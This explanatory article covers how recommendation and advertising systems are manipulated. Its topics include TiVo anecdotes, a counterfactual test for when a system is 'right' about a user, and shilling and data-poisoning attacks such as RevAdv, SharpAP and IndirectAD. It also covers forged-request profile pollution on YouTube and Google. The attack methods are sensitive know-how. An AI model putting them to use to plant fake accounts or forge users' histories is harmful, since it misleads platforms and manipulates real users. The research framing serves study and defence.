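# How recommendation and advertising systems are gamed by deliberate inputs, and how a fooled system differs from one that is right about the user

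## What does it mean for a system to be fooled about a user, or to be right?

A recommender system is software that ranks items (videos, products, songs) for a person by predicted interest. An online advertising system chooses which of many competing ads to show a particular visitor. Both work mainly from recorded behaviour such as viewing, buying and clicking, and neither can directly observe what a person wants. Anyone who can change the record can therefore change the system's estimate of what that person wants. Sellers do this to promote products, fraudsters to raise the price of ads, and ordinary users to get better suggestions or keep something hidden.

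Users were already trying to steer recommendation systems in 2002. On 26 November that year, the Wall Street Journal ran a story by Jeffrey Zaslow about owners of TiVo, a digital video recorder that recorded some programmes unasked, based on what it predicted its owner would like. A forum member, vniow, reposted the text in *what to do when your tivo thinks youre a pregnant gay man*. Basil Iwanyk, a film executive in Los Angeles, noticed that his recorder kept choosing programmes with gay themes. He was straight, and he recorded war films and other "guy stuff" to correct it. It then started recording documentaries on Joseph Goebbels and Adolf Eichmann. David Cohen, a lawyer in Philadelphia, gave a thumbs down to everything Korean after his recorder started recording Korean news, and the next day it recorded the Chinese news. Dino Leon, a salon owner in Michigan, instead tried to mislead a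 recorder that was right about him. It had inferred that he and his partner were gay, and for fun they fed it "redneck" programmes such as Jerry Springer's talk show, but it kept recording gay shows.

People told a reporter these stories because they were funny, and there is no sign that anyone checked them against what the recorders had stored, so they are good evidence of the variety of things that can happen but weak evidence of how often they did. TiVo's general manager, Brodie Keast, answered that the box was merely "reacting to feedback you give it". That is a fair description of nearly every system discussed below, and it applies equally to Leon's recorder, which stayed correct, and Iwanyk's.

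### How a recommender arrives at a score

Recommendation and advertising systems start from a log of signals about their users. YouTube lists its main signals on a help page: watch history, search history, channel subscriptions, likes, dislikes, "Not interested" clicks and answers to satisfaction surveys. A user profile is what a system has recorded or inferred about one person.

Engineers sort the signals into two groups. Explicit feedback, such as a star rating or a click on a dislike button, states a preference. With implicit feedback, the system infers the preference from activity, as the thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) puts it. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful because people generate it simply by using the service, but it is harder to interpret. *Does Weighting Improve Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems?* (2025) notes that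 in a table that marks each interaction with a one, a zero may mean that the user disliked a film or never came across it. A one is also ambiguous, because a purchase is recorded the same way whether the buyer wanted the item or bought it for somebody else.

Collaborative filtering then predicts what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of people with similar records. Shardanand and Maes (1995) built an early example, a music recommender named Ringo, and reported results from more than 2,000 users. There are now many versions. Some give every user and every item a short list of numbers and multiply the two lists together, and the more advanced ones use deep learning. The easiest version to follow compares items with items, and it happens to be the one TiVo used. Greg Linden's blog post *Tivo Suggestions paper* (2005) quotes the company's engineers Kamal Ali and Wijnand van Stam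 describing a show-to-show form of collaborative filtering. (Linden loved his TiVo and thought its suggestions mediocre.)

*Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) gives the arithmetic. Take a table $X$ with a row for each user and a column for each item, where $X_{uj}=1$ if user $u$ has interacted with item $j$ and $0$ if not. From all the rows together the system learns a second table $B$, in which $B_{ji}$ expresses how similar items $j$ and $i$ are. The score of item $i$ for user $u$ is then

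$$S_{ui}=\sum_j X_{uj}B_{ji}.$$

The system scores each candidate item by adding up its similarity to every entry in the user's record, then shows the items with the highest scores.

Suppose the candidate is a documentary on Eichmann, with a similarity of 0.4 to a certain war film, 0.05 to a sitcom and 0 to a cooking show. If an owner has recorded the sitcom and the cooking show, the documentary scores 0.05. Adding the war film raises the score to 0.45, and two more war films of the same similarity raise it to 1.25, whatever his reasons for recording them. By then the documentary may well be at the top of his list.

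The formula also shows two places where someone can interfere, the user's own row and $B$. A strategic user changes their own row by acting on a belief about how present behaviour will change later recommendations, as Iwanyk did. In obfuscation, a user produces false activity to hide or blur their real interests. In profile pollution, an outsider inserts false activity into one real person's profile without that person's knowledge. Because the system learns $B$ from everybody's rows, invented accounts that rate, click or buy can alter the scores of people who have no connection to those accounts. This is a fake-profile attack, or shilling. It is a form of data poisoning, which means adding false records to the data a model learns from so that its output changes for other people.

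### How an ad is chosen

Ad selection also involves money and several more parties. *Your Online Interests* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014) described the market around DoubleClick, then one of the largest ad exchanges. The three kinds of targeting it described differ considerably in what they assume about a person.

Contextual targeting matches the ad to the page. A car insurer advertises on a site about cars because visitors probably own or want one, and the visitor's history plays almost no part. Re-marketing shows a company's ads to people recorded as having visited its site. The exchange needs only a list of cookie identifiers, the codes it uses to recognise a returning browser. Someone who asks the insurer for a quote and leaves without buying may then see the insurer's discounts on an unrelated site. Behavioural targeting chooses ads by interest categories inferred from a person's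 past browsing. Tracking code on many websites sends the exchange each page's address and keywords along with the cookie identifier, and the exchange turns these into nested categories, such as films, then action films, then superhero films. A person who has looked at several insurers' sites may then see an ad from an insurer whose site they have never visited.

The auction begins when a visitor opens a page with an ad slot. The page requests an ad, and the exchange invites bids for that visitor. Advertisers have already described the audience they want and the most they will pay. The winning ad appears on the page, and the website's owner typically keeps 68 per cent of the revenue. According to figures that Meng and colleagues cite, advertisers paid on average 2.6 times as much for targeted ads as for untargeted ones, so a dishonest website owner has a reason to want visitors with more valuable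 profiles.

An ad is a worse guide than a recommendation to a system's estimate of a visitor, because ads are chosen by auction. An advertiser with a large budget and a loosely defined audience can outbid one whose category fits the visitor exactly. A contextual ad can also suit a visitor perfectly even though nobody estimated anything about that visitor.

### Fooled, misread and right

Deliberate input is behaviour or text that someone, whether the user or another party, produces in order to change a system's output. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) model the difference between deliberate and ordinary behaviour. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way benefits them most at that moment. A strategic user chooses the behaviour they expect to benefit them most over the whole series of recommendations, given what they believe about how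 the algorithm will react. Recommenders generally assume that users are naive. However, both kinds of user can produce the same click, and Cen and colleagues note that platforms cannot easily tell which motive is behind it.

A system is fooled about a user if its estimate is false because someone chose the input to make it false. It is right about the user if its estimate is true and would have been different if the fact had been different. These are working definitions for sorting cases, not standard terms in computer science, and other definitions could also be reasonable. They combine the questions of whether anyone shaped the input on purpose and whether the estimate is true, which are easy to confuse.

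| | The estimate is false | The estimate is true |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate input** | Fake accounts click on a product, and the system recommends it to people who have no use for it. The system is fooled. | A metal fan plays metal more often than usual so that the service will suggest more of it. |
| **No deliberate input** | A customer buys a baby book as a gift, and the shop suggests parenting books. The system has misread the purchase. | Someone watches cooking videos out of a liking for cooking and gets more of them. The system is right. |

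The gift in the lower left cell is a real case, which Zaslow describes. Ray Everett-Church, a privacy consultant, bought a baby book from Amazon for a pregnant friend, and Amazon then showed him parenting books for weeks. Techdirt's *Gay Or TiVo?* describes the same experience with a guide to the GMAT, the business-school entrance test, years after its writer finished business school. In a present-day version, Engadget's *Stop getting bad YouTube recommendations with 4 simple steps* warns that a child using a parent's account fills it with false signs of interest. Nobody in these three cases was trying to deceive the system. In the third, the estimate may accurately describe the child, because the system profiles an account, which more than one person can use.

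Game theorists have modelled behaviour like the metal fan's. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes users who like, comment on and watch a type of content more than they want to at the time, so that it will appear in their feed later. Their input is deliberate and in a sense exaggerated, but it leads the system to a correct estimate of what they want.

Iwanyk's war films do not fit the table neatly. On the definition above, he misled his recorder without fooling it. He chose the input and the estimate came out false, but he was trying to make the estimate more accurate and overshot, not trying to pass for an admirer of Goebbels. The intention matters because a person who overshoots will usually notice and correct the estimate again, while a person who profits from the false estimate will not.

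### A counterfactual test

The upper right cell holds more than one kind of case. Leon's recorder belongs there because he supplied deliberate input and the estimate was true, but he was trying to mislead the system and failed. The definition of "right about the user" provides a test for telling such cases apart, which is whether the estimate would most probably have changed if the fact about the person had been different but the input had come about in the same way.

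The words "the way the input came about" are necessary. A recommender computes its scores from the record, so if the record itself stays fixed, no estimate will ever change, whatever the truth may be. The question is whether a different fact would have left a different trace. Write $F$ for the fact, $a$ for everything else that shaped the record, $x=g(F,a)$ for the record and $h(x)$ for the estimate. An estimate passes if

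$$h(g(F,a))\neq h(g(\text{not }F,a)).$$

It can fail at either step. If $g$ does not depend on $F$, the record contains no information about the fact. If $h$ does not depend on $x$, the system ignores any information the record contains, as when it shows everyone the same list of bestsellers whatever they have watched. One person's false clicks cannot mislead such a system about that person's taste, but it can be right about that taste only by luck. A system that does respond to the record can be misled, because it applies the same $h$ whether the clicks in $x$ are honest or planted.

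The inference that the fan likes metal passes the test, because he would not have spent his evenings training the service to play it if he disliked it. The inference that Everett-Church is interested in parenting fails, since he would have bought the baby book for his friend whether or not he had any such interest.

Suppose a website owner loads a car insurer's page in an invisible frame in every visitor's browser. The exchange records a visit each time and files each visitor under car insurance. One visitor really is looking for car insurance that week, so the estimate about her is true, and the insurer that pays to reach her gets what it paid for. But if she had no car and wanted none, the frame would still load and the exchange would still file her under car insurance, so the estimate fails the test. By the definitions above, the exchange is not fooled about her, because its estimate of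 her interest is true, but it is not right about her either, because the estimate is true only by luck.

Philosophers have long known of cases like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* quotes one from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who wrote around 770 CE. Thirsty travellers see a mirage, take it for water, walk to the spot and find real water under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was true, but they would have held it even if the ground had been dry. In 1981 Robert Nozick made it a requirement of knowledge that the person would not believe the claim if it were false, a condition now known as sensitivity. His version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* states it, holds the method of forming the belief constant. The phrase "the way the input came about" serves the same purpose above.

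Most epistemologists today reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. It has odd consequences, for instance that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he is not a handless man deceived by a demon. This is a serious objection to a theory of knowledge, but it matters much less here, because the test is only whether an estimate depended on a fact, not whether a recommender "knows" anything. The main rival condition, safety, requires that a belief be true in every nearby situation in which the person would hold it. An estimate based on the invisible frame fails this condition too, because in a nearby situation the visitor has no car and the exchange still files her under car insurance.

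A harder case is the visitor who has also browsed insurers' sites on her own. If she lacked the interest, her own visits would disappear from the record, but the visits planted by the frame might still keep her in the category. The estimate would then fail the test even though her own visits were good evidence for it. The sensible remedy is to remove the planted visits first and test what remains, but in practice someone has to know which visits were planted.

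The test also applies where nobody is manipulating the system. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, start from a legal puzzle about a bus that has caused harm. In one version, a witness who is accurate about 70 per cent of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, the only evidence is that Blue Bus owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. The odds of error are equal, yet courts accept the first kind of evidence and typically will not base a finding on the second alone. Enoch and colleagues attribute the difference to sensitivity. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus's market share would still have been 70 per cent. Now suppose a service recommends football to every man in a city because 70 per cent of them watch it. It will be correct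 about most of them but not right about any individual man in the sense defined here. A second service could reach the same 70 per cent by reading each man's own viewing. The accuracy figures alone would not distinguish the two services, although a false viewing record would mislead the second and not affect the first.

### Right about what?

A system can be right about at least four things: a user's past behaviour, a lasting taste, a personal attribute such as age or sexual orientation, or the next click. In practice, it can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

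Amazon's record of Everett-Church's baby book was correct, since his account had bought it, but the suggestions that followed implied a taste he didn't have. He joked that Amazon seemed to have decided he was "a pregnant gay man", but there is no sign that it had estimated any such personal attribute.

The same goes for Iwanyk. Show-to-show filtering scores each programme without needing to record the owner's sexuality, and "gay" was his own summary of a list of recordings. People still interpret their feeds this way. Heggestad's *Coming Out through Algorithms* describes articles with titles like "TikTok Thinks I'm Gay", whose writers credit the app's recommendations with revealing their orientation to them. A feed can closely match a person's orientation even if the company has never recorded it. Behavioural ad profiles come closer to labelling a person because they store named categories,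 though the examples Meng and colleagues give are interests. A re-marketing list records only that a certain browser opened a certain page, and if the page loaded in an invisible frame, that record can be accurate even though the person never saw the page.

Engineers mostly judge a recommendation system by how well it predicts the next click. *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models* (2026) describes the usual task, which is to use a table of past interactions to score every pairing of user and item, then check the scores against later interactions. A system can do well on that check and still be wrong about what people like, because people click on things they do not enjoy. For this reason or a similar one, YouTube separately measures whether viewers choose a recommended video, how long they watch it, and whether they say in surveys or by likes that they enjoyed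 it.

Each of the four needs its own ground truth, meaning an independent record of the fact that the system estimates. A receipt can verify a purchase, and a log can verify a click. There is often little evidence of taste beyond what the person says, which is not always reliable. A columnist in Time spent a Sunday afternoon pressing thumbs up and thumbs down to correct his new TiVo's prediction that he would enjoy *Boy Meets World*, a family sitcom. Several months later he admitted that he did like it.

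## How do fake accounts change what a recommender shows to real users?

A fake-profile attack uses invented accounts to change other people's recommendations. The attacker usually wants one product, the target item, to appear more often (a push attack) or a competitor's product to appear less often (a nuke attack). Some attackers may just want to make the recommendations so bad that customers leave for another site. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) cites a precedent from Sony Pictures, which admitted in June 2001 that it had promoted several new films with quotes from critics who did not exist.

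### Three false neighbours

The attack is easiest to follow on a neighbour-based recommender. To predict how much a user named Ana would like a film she has not rated, the system finds the few people who have rated the film and whose ratings correlate best with hers. It then averages their ratings of the film.

Suppose the system uses five neighbours, and Ana's five, from most to least similar, gave the film 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 out of 5. The prediction is the mean, 2.0, so the film stays off her list. An attacker then adds three accounts that each rate the film 5 and whose ratings correlate with Ana's more closely than the last three neighbours' do. The new accounts replace those three neighbours. The five ratings are now 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5, so the prediction rises to 3.8, even though Ana has done nothing and the two real people most like her still dislike the film.

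The fake account's 5 can raise the target film's predicted rating for Ana only if the system chooses the account as one of her neighbours. To be chosen, the account must also rate other films, called filler items, in a way that resembles real users' ratings. If it rates only the target, which Ana has not rated, the two have no rated films in common, so the system cannot compute a correlation between them and will never choose the account as her neighbour.

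A fake account also needs more than a handful of filler items. Two people who have rated only three films in common can agree perfectly by chance, so practical systems scale a correlation down when the overlap is small. Suppose a system multiplies the correlation by $n/50$ when two users share $n$ films, with $n$ below 50. A real neighbour with a correlation of 0.6 over 40 shared films gets 0.48. A fake account that matches Ana perfectly on five films gets only 0.1, but one with a correlation of 0.5 over 60 films keeps its 0.5 and displaces the real neighbour. Lam and Riedl note that an earlier attack worked badly against such systems when its accounts rated too few items, so they had their own fake accounts rate every film in the system.

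*Promoting Recommendations* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2002) described an attack on collaborative filtering. Lam and Riedl report that experiments by O'Mahony's group both raised and lowered the predictions of a neighbour-based system. Lam and Riedl then added between 25 and 100 fake accounts to a large set of film ratings and tested a second algorithm, which compares items instead of people. They looked at ranked lists as well as predicted ratings, because a person who reads only the top ten is unaffected by a change in the score of the 500th film. They concluded that the field needed new ways to evaluate and detect shilling.

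### What the attacker has to know

Four standard attacks differ only in how the fake accounts rate everything other than the target.

| Attack | Ratings besides the target's | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Filler items, with random scores around the average for the whole system | The mean and spread of all ratings |
| Average | Filler items, each scored near that item's own average | The average rating of each filler item |
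| Bandwagon | High scores for a few bestsellers, random scores for filler items | Which items are popular |
| Segment | High scores for items similar to the target, low or random scores for others | What the intended audience already likes |

Lam and Riedl's random attack drew its film ratings from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The average attack instead rates each film near that film's own average, as real users tend to do, so its fake accounts make more convincing neighbours. Many sites print that average beside the item. A sales chart gives an attacker enough information for a bandwagon attack, because nearly everyone has rated the blockbusters and accounts that praise them overlap with many real users. None of this information is secret, and O'Mahony (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even with little knowledge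 of the domain.

A segment attack promotes an item to a chosen group of users instead of to everyone. To push a new fantasy novel, the attacker creates accounts that give high ratings to it and to popular fantasy novels. The system then recommends the new novel to fantasy readers, who are the people most likely to buy it. This is also less conspicuous than promoting the novel to everyone. Lam and Riedl point out that a heavy metal album might arouse suspicion if it were recommended to a classical music connoisseur.

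The segment attack also suits recommenders that compare items with items, as TiVo's did. These have no neighbouring users to displace, so the attacker has to raise the similarity between the target and something the user already has. One common measure divides the number of people who have both items by the square root of the product of the two items' audience sizes. Suppose ten people own an obscure novel, 400 own a bestseller, and two own both. The similarity is $2/\sqrt{10\times 400}$, or about 0.03. Twenty fake accounts that buy both books raise it to $22/\sqrt{30\times 420}$, or about 0.20, so the obscure novel scores higher for every real person who owns the bestseller. Twenty accounts with random filler would spread their effect over thousands of pairs of items and hardly change any pair's similarity.

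*Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) surveys more than 30 published attacks. Most attacks rely on invented users, but some add false links to the outside databases that a recommender consults, or alter the product photos that some recommenders use to place items nobody has rated yet. According to the survey, recommenders are harder to poison than some other systems. Changing a single pixel can be enough to make an image classifier fail, but someone attacking a recommender has to plant many user-item interactions, usually without access to the model and with only a fraction of the data.

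### Computing the fake records

The four standard attacks are rules of thumb. Since about 2016 researchers have increasingly treated the fake records as something to calculate. Write $R$ for the real users' records, $F$ for the fake ones and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The attacker's problem, as Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, set it out, is in essence

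$$\min_F\; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*;R)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\,R\cup F).$$

The right-hand side describes what the company does. It trains its model on all the records it has, real and fake together, and ends up with the parameters $\theta^*$ that fit them best. The left-hand side is the attacker's choice of fake records, given that the company will train on them. $L_{\text{attack}}$ is small when the target item ranks high for real users. A typical version is

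$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\sum_u \log\frac{e^{s_{ut}}}{\sum_i e^{s_{ui}}},$$

where $s_{ui}$ is the model's score of item $i$ for real user $u$, and $t$ is the target item. The fraction gets closer to 1 as the target's score pulls away from the scores of all the other items. The attacker also has a budget, which caps the number of fake accounts at some share of the real users and the number of items that each account may touch.

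The attacker changes the recommendations indirectly, by adding fake records to the data the company uses to train its model. Unless the company has some other way to tell fake accounts from real ones, it cannot exclude the fake records $F$ without also excluding real people with similar records.

There are too many possible sets of fake records to try them all. MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings that nearly everyone in this field uses, has about 3,200 films after Xie and colleagues' filtering. With 60 fake accounts of 38 films each, the number of combinations has more than 5,000 digits. The leading methods therefore let each entry in the table of fake records take any value, such as 0.3, instead of only one (watched) or zero (not watched). They train a model on the real and fake records, find small changes to the fake entries that would reduce the attack loss, and apply them. They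 then turn each account's highest entries back into ones and the rest into zeros, and repeat the process many times.

### Attacking a model that the attacker cannot see

The calculation needs a model to train, and companies do not publish theirs, so attackers train a surrogate model on whatever records they can get. They hope that fake accounts designed against the surrogate will also work on the real system.

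Security researchers use three labels for what an attacker knows. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the model and all the records, a black-box attacker knows neither, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere between. Authors use these labels loosely. For example, Xie and colleagues call their setting grey-box because the attacker does not know the model, but they give that attacker every real user's record. They suggest that an attacker could collect such records through open interfaces or by scraping public profiles, which is plausible for a site with public reviews but much less so for a video service's viewing logs.

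Fake accounts designed against one recommender can be less effective on another. Xie and colleagues used RevAdv, an attack that Tang, Wen and Wang published in 2020, to promote five randomly chosen films in MovieLens-1M. They designed the fake accounts against a surrogate, a model that stands in for the system under attack. Their surrogate was WRMF, one of the models that multiply a user's list of numbers by a film's. When the attacked system also ran WRMF, the share of users who saw a target film in their top ten rose by 32 per cent over its level without an attack. With the same fake accounts, it rose by only 16 per cent on BPR, which learns to rank the films a person watched above those they did not, and by 22 per cent on LightGCN, which spreads information along the network of users and films. Fake accounts designed against LightGCN did better on LightGCN than those designed against WRMF,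 but worse on WRMF and BPR. In both cases the fake accounts were fitted to peculiarities of the surrogate.

The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, SharpAP, is to design the accounts against a deliberately unfavourable version of the surrogate. After training the surrogate, the attacker shifts its parameters by a small amount $\Delta$ in whichever direction damages the attack most, and then chooses fake records that work even so:

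$$\min_F\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*+\Delta;\,R).$$

The training step is unchanged. The limit $\epsilon$ sets how far the parameters may move. If it is too small, the method is the same as the old attack, and if it is too large, the shifted surrogate no longer resembles a working recommender.

Xie and colleagues support this with a proof that the attack loss on the unknown model, with parameters $\theta_v$, has a ceiling:

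$$L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_v)\;\le\; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*)\|+\tfrac{K}{2}\epsilon^2.$$

The middle term measures how steeply the loss changes around the surrogate, and $K$ limits how quickly that steepness can vary. SharpAP in effect reduces the first two terms together. However, the proof assumes that the unknown model's parameters lie within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's, which is doubtful. In a model that multiplies two lists of numbers, rotating all the lists in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so two models can make identical recommendations with parameters that are far apart. The proof explains why SharpAP might work, but the experiments have to show whether it does.

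These experiments, like nearly all the evidence on fake-profile attacks, took place offline on public datasets, so no one saw the recommendations. The researchers train a model on old records, add the fake accounts, retrain it and count how many real users now have a target item in their top 20. This count, called the hit ratio, shows that the attack moved the item up users' lists. It does not show that the system was fooled about any particular user, because the test doesn't measure whether that user would have liked the item. When targets are chosen at random, it is fair to assume that most users would not.

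In their main comparison on MovieLens-1M, Xie and colleagues added about 60 fake accounts, equal to 1 per cent of the number of real users, and averaged the results of ten runs. The table shows the percentage of real users whose top 20 recommendations included at least one of the five target films. SGL and SimGCL are refinements of LightGCN.

| Attacked model | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
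|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same type as the surrogate) | 6.1 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| BPR | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| LightGCN | 4.2 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| SGL | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| SimGCL | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Consistent with the theory, SharpAP adds about 5 per cent to RevAdv's hit ratio on WRMF, where transfer was never a problem, and about 30 per cent on BPR and LightGCN. (The paper's headline gains of 48 per cent on BPR and 27 per cent on WRMF compare SharpAP with no attack.) It also improved four other recent attacks, including on two further datasets, Amazon book purchases and check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing network. The SimGCL result is hard to trust. The paper reports SimGCL's hit ratio without an attack as 1.5 per cent in these results and 2.4 per cent in another set on the same data, where the only stated change was the surrogate. A surrogate cannot affect a model that nobody has attacked,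 and the discrepancy is as large as the attack's whole effect on SimGCL.

The number of extra real users who see a promoted item depends heavily on the dataset. On MovieLens, which has about 6,000 users, 60 fake accounts with SharpAP would put a target film in front of roughly 135 more LightGCN users. The Amazon book data has some 52,600 users and 91,600 books, so fake accounts equal to 1 per cent of users means 526 accounts. With up to 57 books each, they would create up to about 30,000 false interactions. If the published rates hold for all the real users, the strongest combination of attacks that Xie and colleagues tried would put a target book in the 20-item lists of between 20 and 50 more people, depending on the model.

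The popularity of the target item also matters, but its effect depends on whether gains are measured in absolute or relative terms. Lam and Riedl expected items with few ratings to be easier to manipulate, while Xie and colleagues conclude that unpopular items are harder to promote. On LightGCN, SharpAP raised the hit ratio of popular films from 8.1 to 13.3 per cent, a relative gain of about 60 per cent. The hit ratio of unpopular films nearly doubled, but only from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. An attacker who needs a large audience would do better to promote an item that is already popular, while someone with an obscure product may be satisfied with nearly doubling a small audience.

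An attacker can also target one group of users. Xie and colleagues tried to promote popular films to the women in MovieLens and not to the men. Without an attack, the hit ratio on the LightGCN recommender was already 5.8 percentage points higher for women than for men. The RevAdv attack widened the gap to 8.2 points, and the SharpAP attack widened it to 10.8.

### Getting by with fewer accounts

On a service with a million users, one per cent means 10,000 fake accounts, each of which has to get past registration checks and then behave like a customer. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attack could work with 0.05 per cent, or 500 accounts on the same service.

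The attack promotes the target through a second product, called the trigger item. Suppose the target is a book on beekeeping and the audience is readers of crime novels. A few fake accounts have little chance of moving the beekeeping book up those readers' lists, but they may be able to move up a crime novel that was already close to the top. If every fake account has bought both books, the system learns to associate the two, and the beekeeping book gets some of the novel's gain. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the bestseller and the obscure novel, except that the attacker also promotes the bestseller.

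To choose the trigger, the attacker takes each candidate in turn, makes one round of changes to promote it in a surrogate model, and picks the item for which the loss falls most. The attacker then gives every fake account both items and optimises the remaining entries to minimise

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{trigger}},$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.5, so that promoting the target and promoting the trigger count equally. Mao and colleagues designed the accounts with a WRMF surrogate and half of each dataset, then trained the attacked models on the whole. They attacked WRMF and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE, and used the 2020 attack by Tang, Wen and Wang as their baseline, the same RevAdv that Xie and colleagues set out to improve.

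These are the results for WRMF with fake accounts at 0.05 per cent of users. The last three columns give the percentage of targeted users who had the target item in their top 20.

| Dataset | Fake accounts | No attack | RevAdv | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Amazon Arts | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Steam (video games) | 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| MovieLens-1M | 1 | 5.82 | 5.36 | 6.20 |

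With twice as many accounts, the figure for Amazon Books was 1.14 per cent, and RevAdv still scored zero. IndirectAD beat RevAdv in all 24 combinations of dataset, model and number of accounts in the main comparison, so a trigger item very probably helps. When Mao and colleagues used a simpler rule, choosing the trigger by its relative popularity with the target group, the attack still reached 0.53 per cent on Amazon Books with ten accounts. Using a trigger item therefore accounts for a good part of the gain, even when the trigger isn't the best available.

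How much it helps is less certain, because the counts behind the percentages are tiny. The Amazon Books figures in the main comparison are all multiples of 0.0952 per cent, or one in 1,050. This suggests that 1.14 per cent is 12 users and 0.38 per cent is four, so five fake accounts reached four people. On MovieLens, 0.05 per cent is one fake account, which appears to add 0.4 points. But WRMF's hit ratio with no attack also differed by 0.4 points between sets of runs, from 5.8 per cent in that set to 5.4 per cent in the set that tested three fake accounts, so the gain could easily be noise.

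The Amazon Books figures also come from a favourable case, in which the targeted users have similar tastes. For a randomly chosen third of all users, IndirectAD's hit ratio on WRMF fell to 0.40 per cent with ten fake accounts and 0.01 per cent with five. RevAdv does not always score zero, either. In a separate test of how easily a detector could spot the fake accounts, again on Amazon Books with WRMF and randomly chosen users, RevAdv reached 0.31 per cent with ten accounts and IndirectAD reached 0.74, an advantage that looks real. With five accounts, RevAdv scored 0.15 per cent and IndirectAD 0.19, a gap that is smaller than IndirectAD's standard deviation of 0.05 and too small to rely on.

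Nobody knows whether 500 fake accounts among a million users would behave like five among 20,000. Their share of all users may not be the right thing to measure. In the example of the two novels, twenty accounts raised the similarity from 0.03 to 0.20 because only ten people had bought the obscure one, and the increase would be the same on a site with ten thousand customers or ten million. But a bigger site has more items competing for the same 20 recommendation slots. Xie and colleagues give this as the reason that extra fake accounts had less effect on Gowalla, with its 14,000 locations, than on MovieLens.

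Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out the cost of creating accounts, checks on the timing of account activity, and large platforms' fraud detection. All of these would make an attack on a live service weaker than the offline figures suggest. But an offline test also ends once the recommendations are produced, so it doesn't measure how people respond to them. Lam and Riedl describe an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which a recommender showed its users manipulated predictions. The users shifted their own ratings towards those predictions, whether or not they were accurate. If the same thing happens after an attack, some of the real users it reaches will add ratings that support the false ones.

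## Has manipulation worked on live recommendation and advertising services?

Researchers have tried to manipulate live services several times since 2013 and have usually succeeded. They kept the experiments small, partly to avoid harming real customers, and ran most of them on their own accounts or browsers. Even so, these tests show whether an attack works against a company's actual algorithm, fraud checks and competing content, which offline tests on old film ratings cannot. The services have changed a good deal since the tests, and the papers seldom record whether a company fixed the weakness.

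### Planting activity in someone else's history

Profile pollution exploits the way browsers load content from other sites. When a page contains content from another site, such as an image or an embedded video, the browser fetches it and may send that site the cookies that identify the user. A malicious page can include a hidden request to YouTube, and if the visitor is logged in, YouTube receives what looks like an action by that visitor. Security engineers call this cross-site request forgery. The attacker only needs the victim to open the page, and doesn't need a password or a flaw in the browser. Xing, Meng and colleagues used this method in *Take This Personally* (2013) to insert false viewing, searches and product visits into records at YouTube, Google and Amazon.

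On YouTube, the researchers tried to get a chosen channel's videos recommended. At the time, YouTube recommended videos that shared viewers with the ones a user had watched for a long time. The researchers looked for "seed" videos that led YouTube to recommend the target videos to a new account, then forged long viewings of those seeds. Some seeds also led YouTube to recommend unwanted videos. Because YouTube never recommended a video the user had already watched, the researchers removed the unwanted ones by forging the start of a viewing of each, without the signal that the user had kept watching.

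For the first test, Xing and colleagues picked 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers and chose 25 target videos from each. They planted the seeds in fresh accounts and then opened 114 ordinary videos, sampled from YouTube traffic at their institution. YouTube listed 20 to 40 suggestions beside each video, two of which depended on the user's history. Target videos took both of those places in all 114 viewings for all 100 channels. The result was the same for a new channel that the researchers had created, which had two short videos with fewer than 70 views each. Its videos never appeared for fresh accounts that the researchers had left alone.

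This perfect result came from an easy test, because the planted viewings were the only evidence YouTube had about those accounts. The researchers also recruited 22 volunteers with long viewing histories and tried to promote a channel with 3,552 subscribers to them. Each volunteer then watched three videos of their own choice. For 14 of the 22 (64 per cent), at least one target video appeared beside each of the three. The paper does not report what YouTube suggested to the volunteers before the attack, but such a small channel would rarely appear three times in a row by chance.

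Ten volunteers shared their histories, which ranged from a few hundred videos to tens of thousands. Longer histories generally gave more protection, but one account with almost 3,500 videos still showed a target video in nearly 80 per cent of viewings. This was probably because YouTube seemed to favour longer videos, and the targets were longer than the videos it would otherwise have recommended to this person. The volunteers watched their three videos straight after the attack, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted. Their histories suggested that YouTube still used viewings from two weeks earlier.

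Google's search engine personalized results using a user's last few searches and a longer-term profile built from the whole search history. Someone who searched for "inexpensive furniture" and then for "maternity clothes", for example, tended to get cheap maternity clothes. To exploit the short-term context, the researchers forged one to three searches for words distinctive to the page they wanted to promote. To change the long-term profile, they forged 25 searches and counted a success only if the page kept its higher ranking through 20 unrelated searches. They tried 25 different sets of words for each page and needed only one to work.

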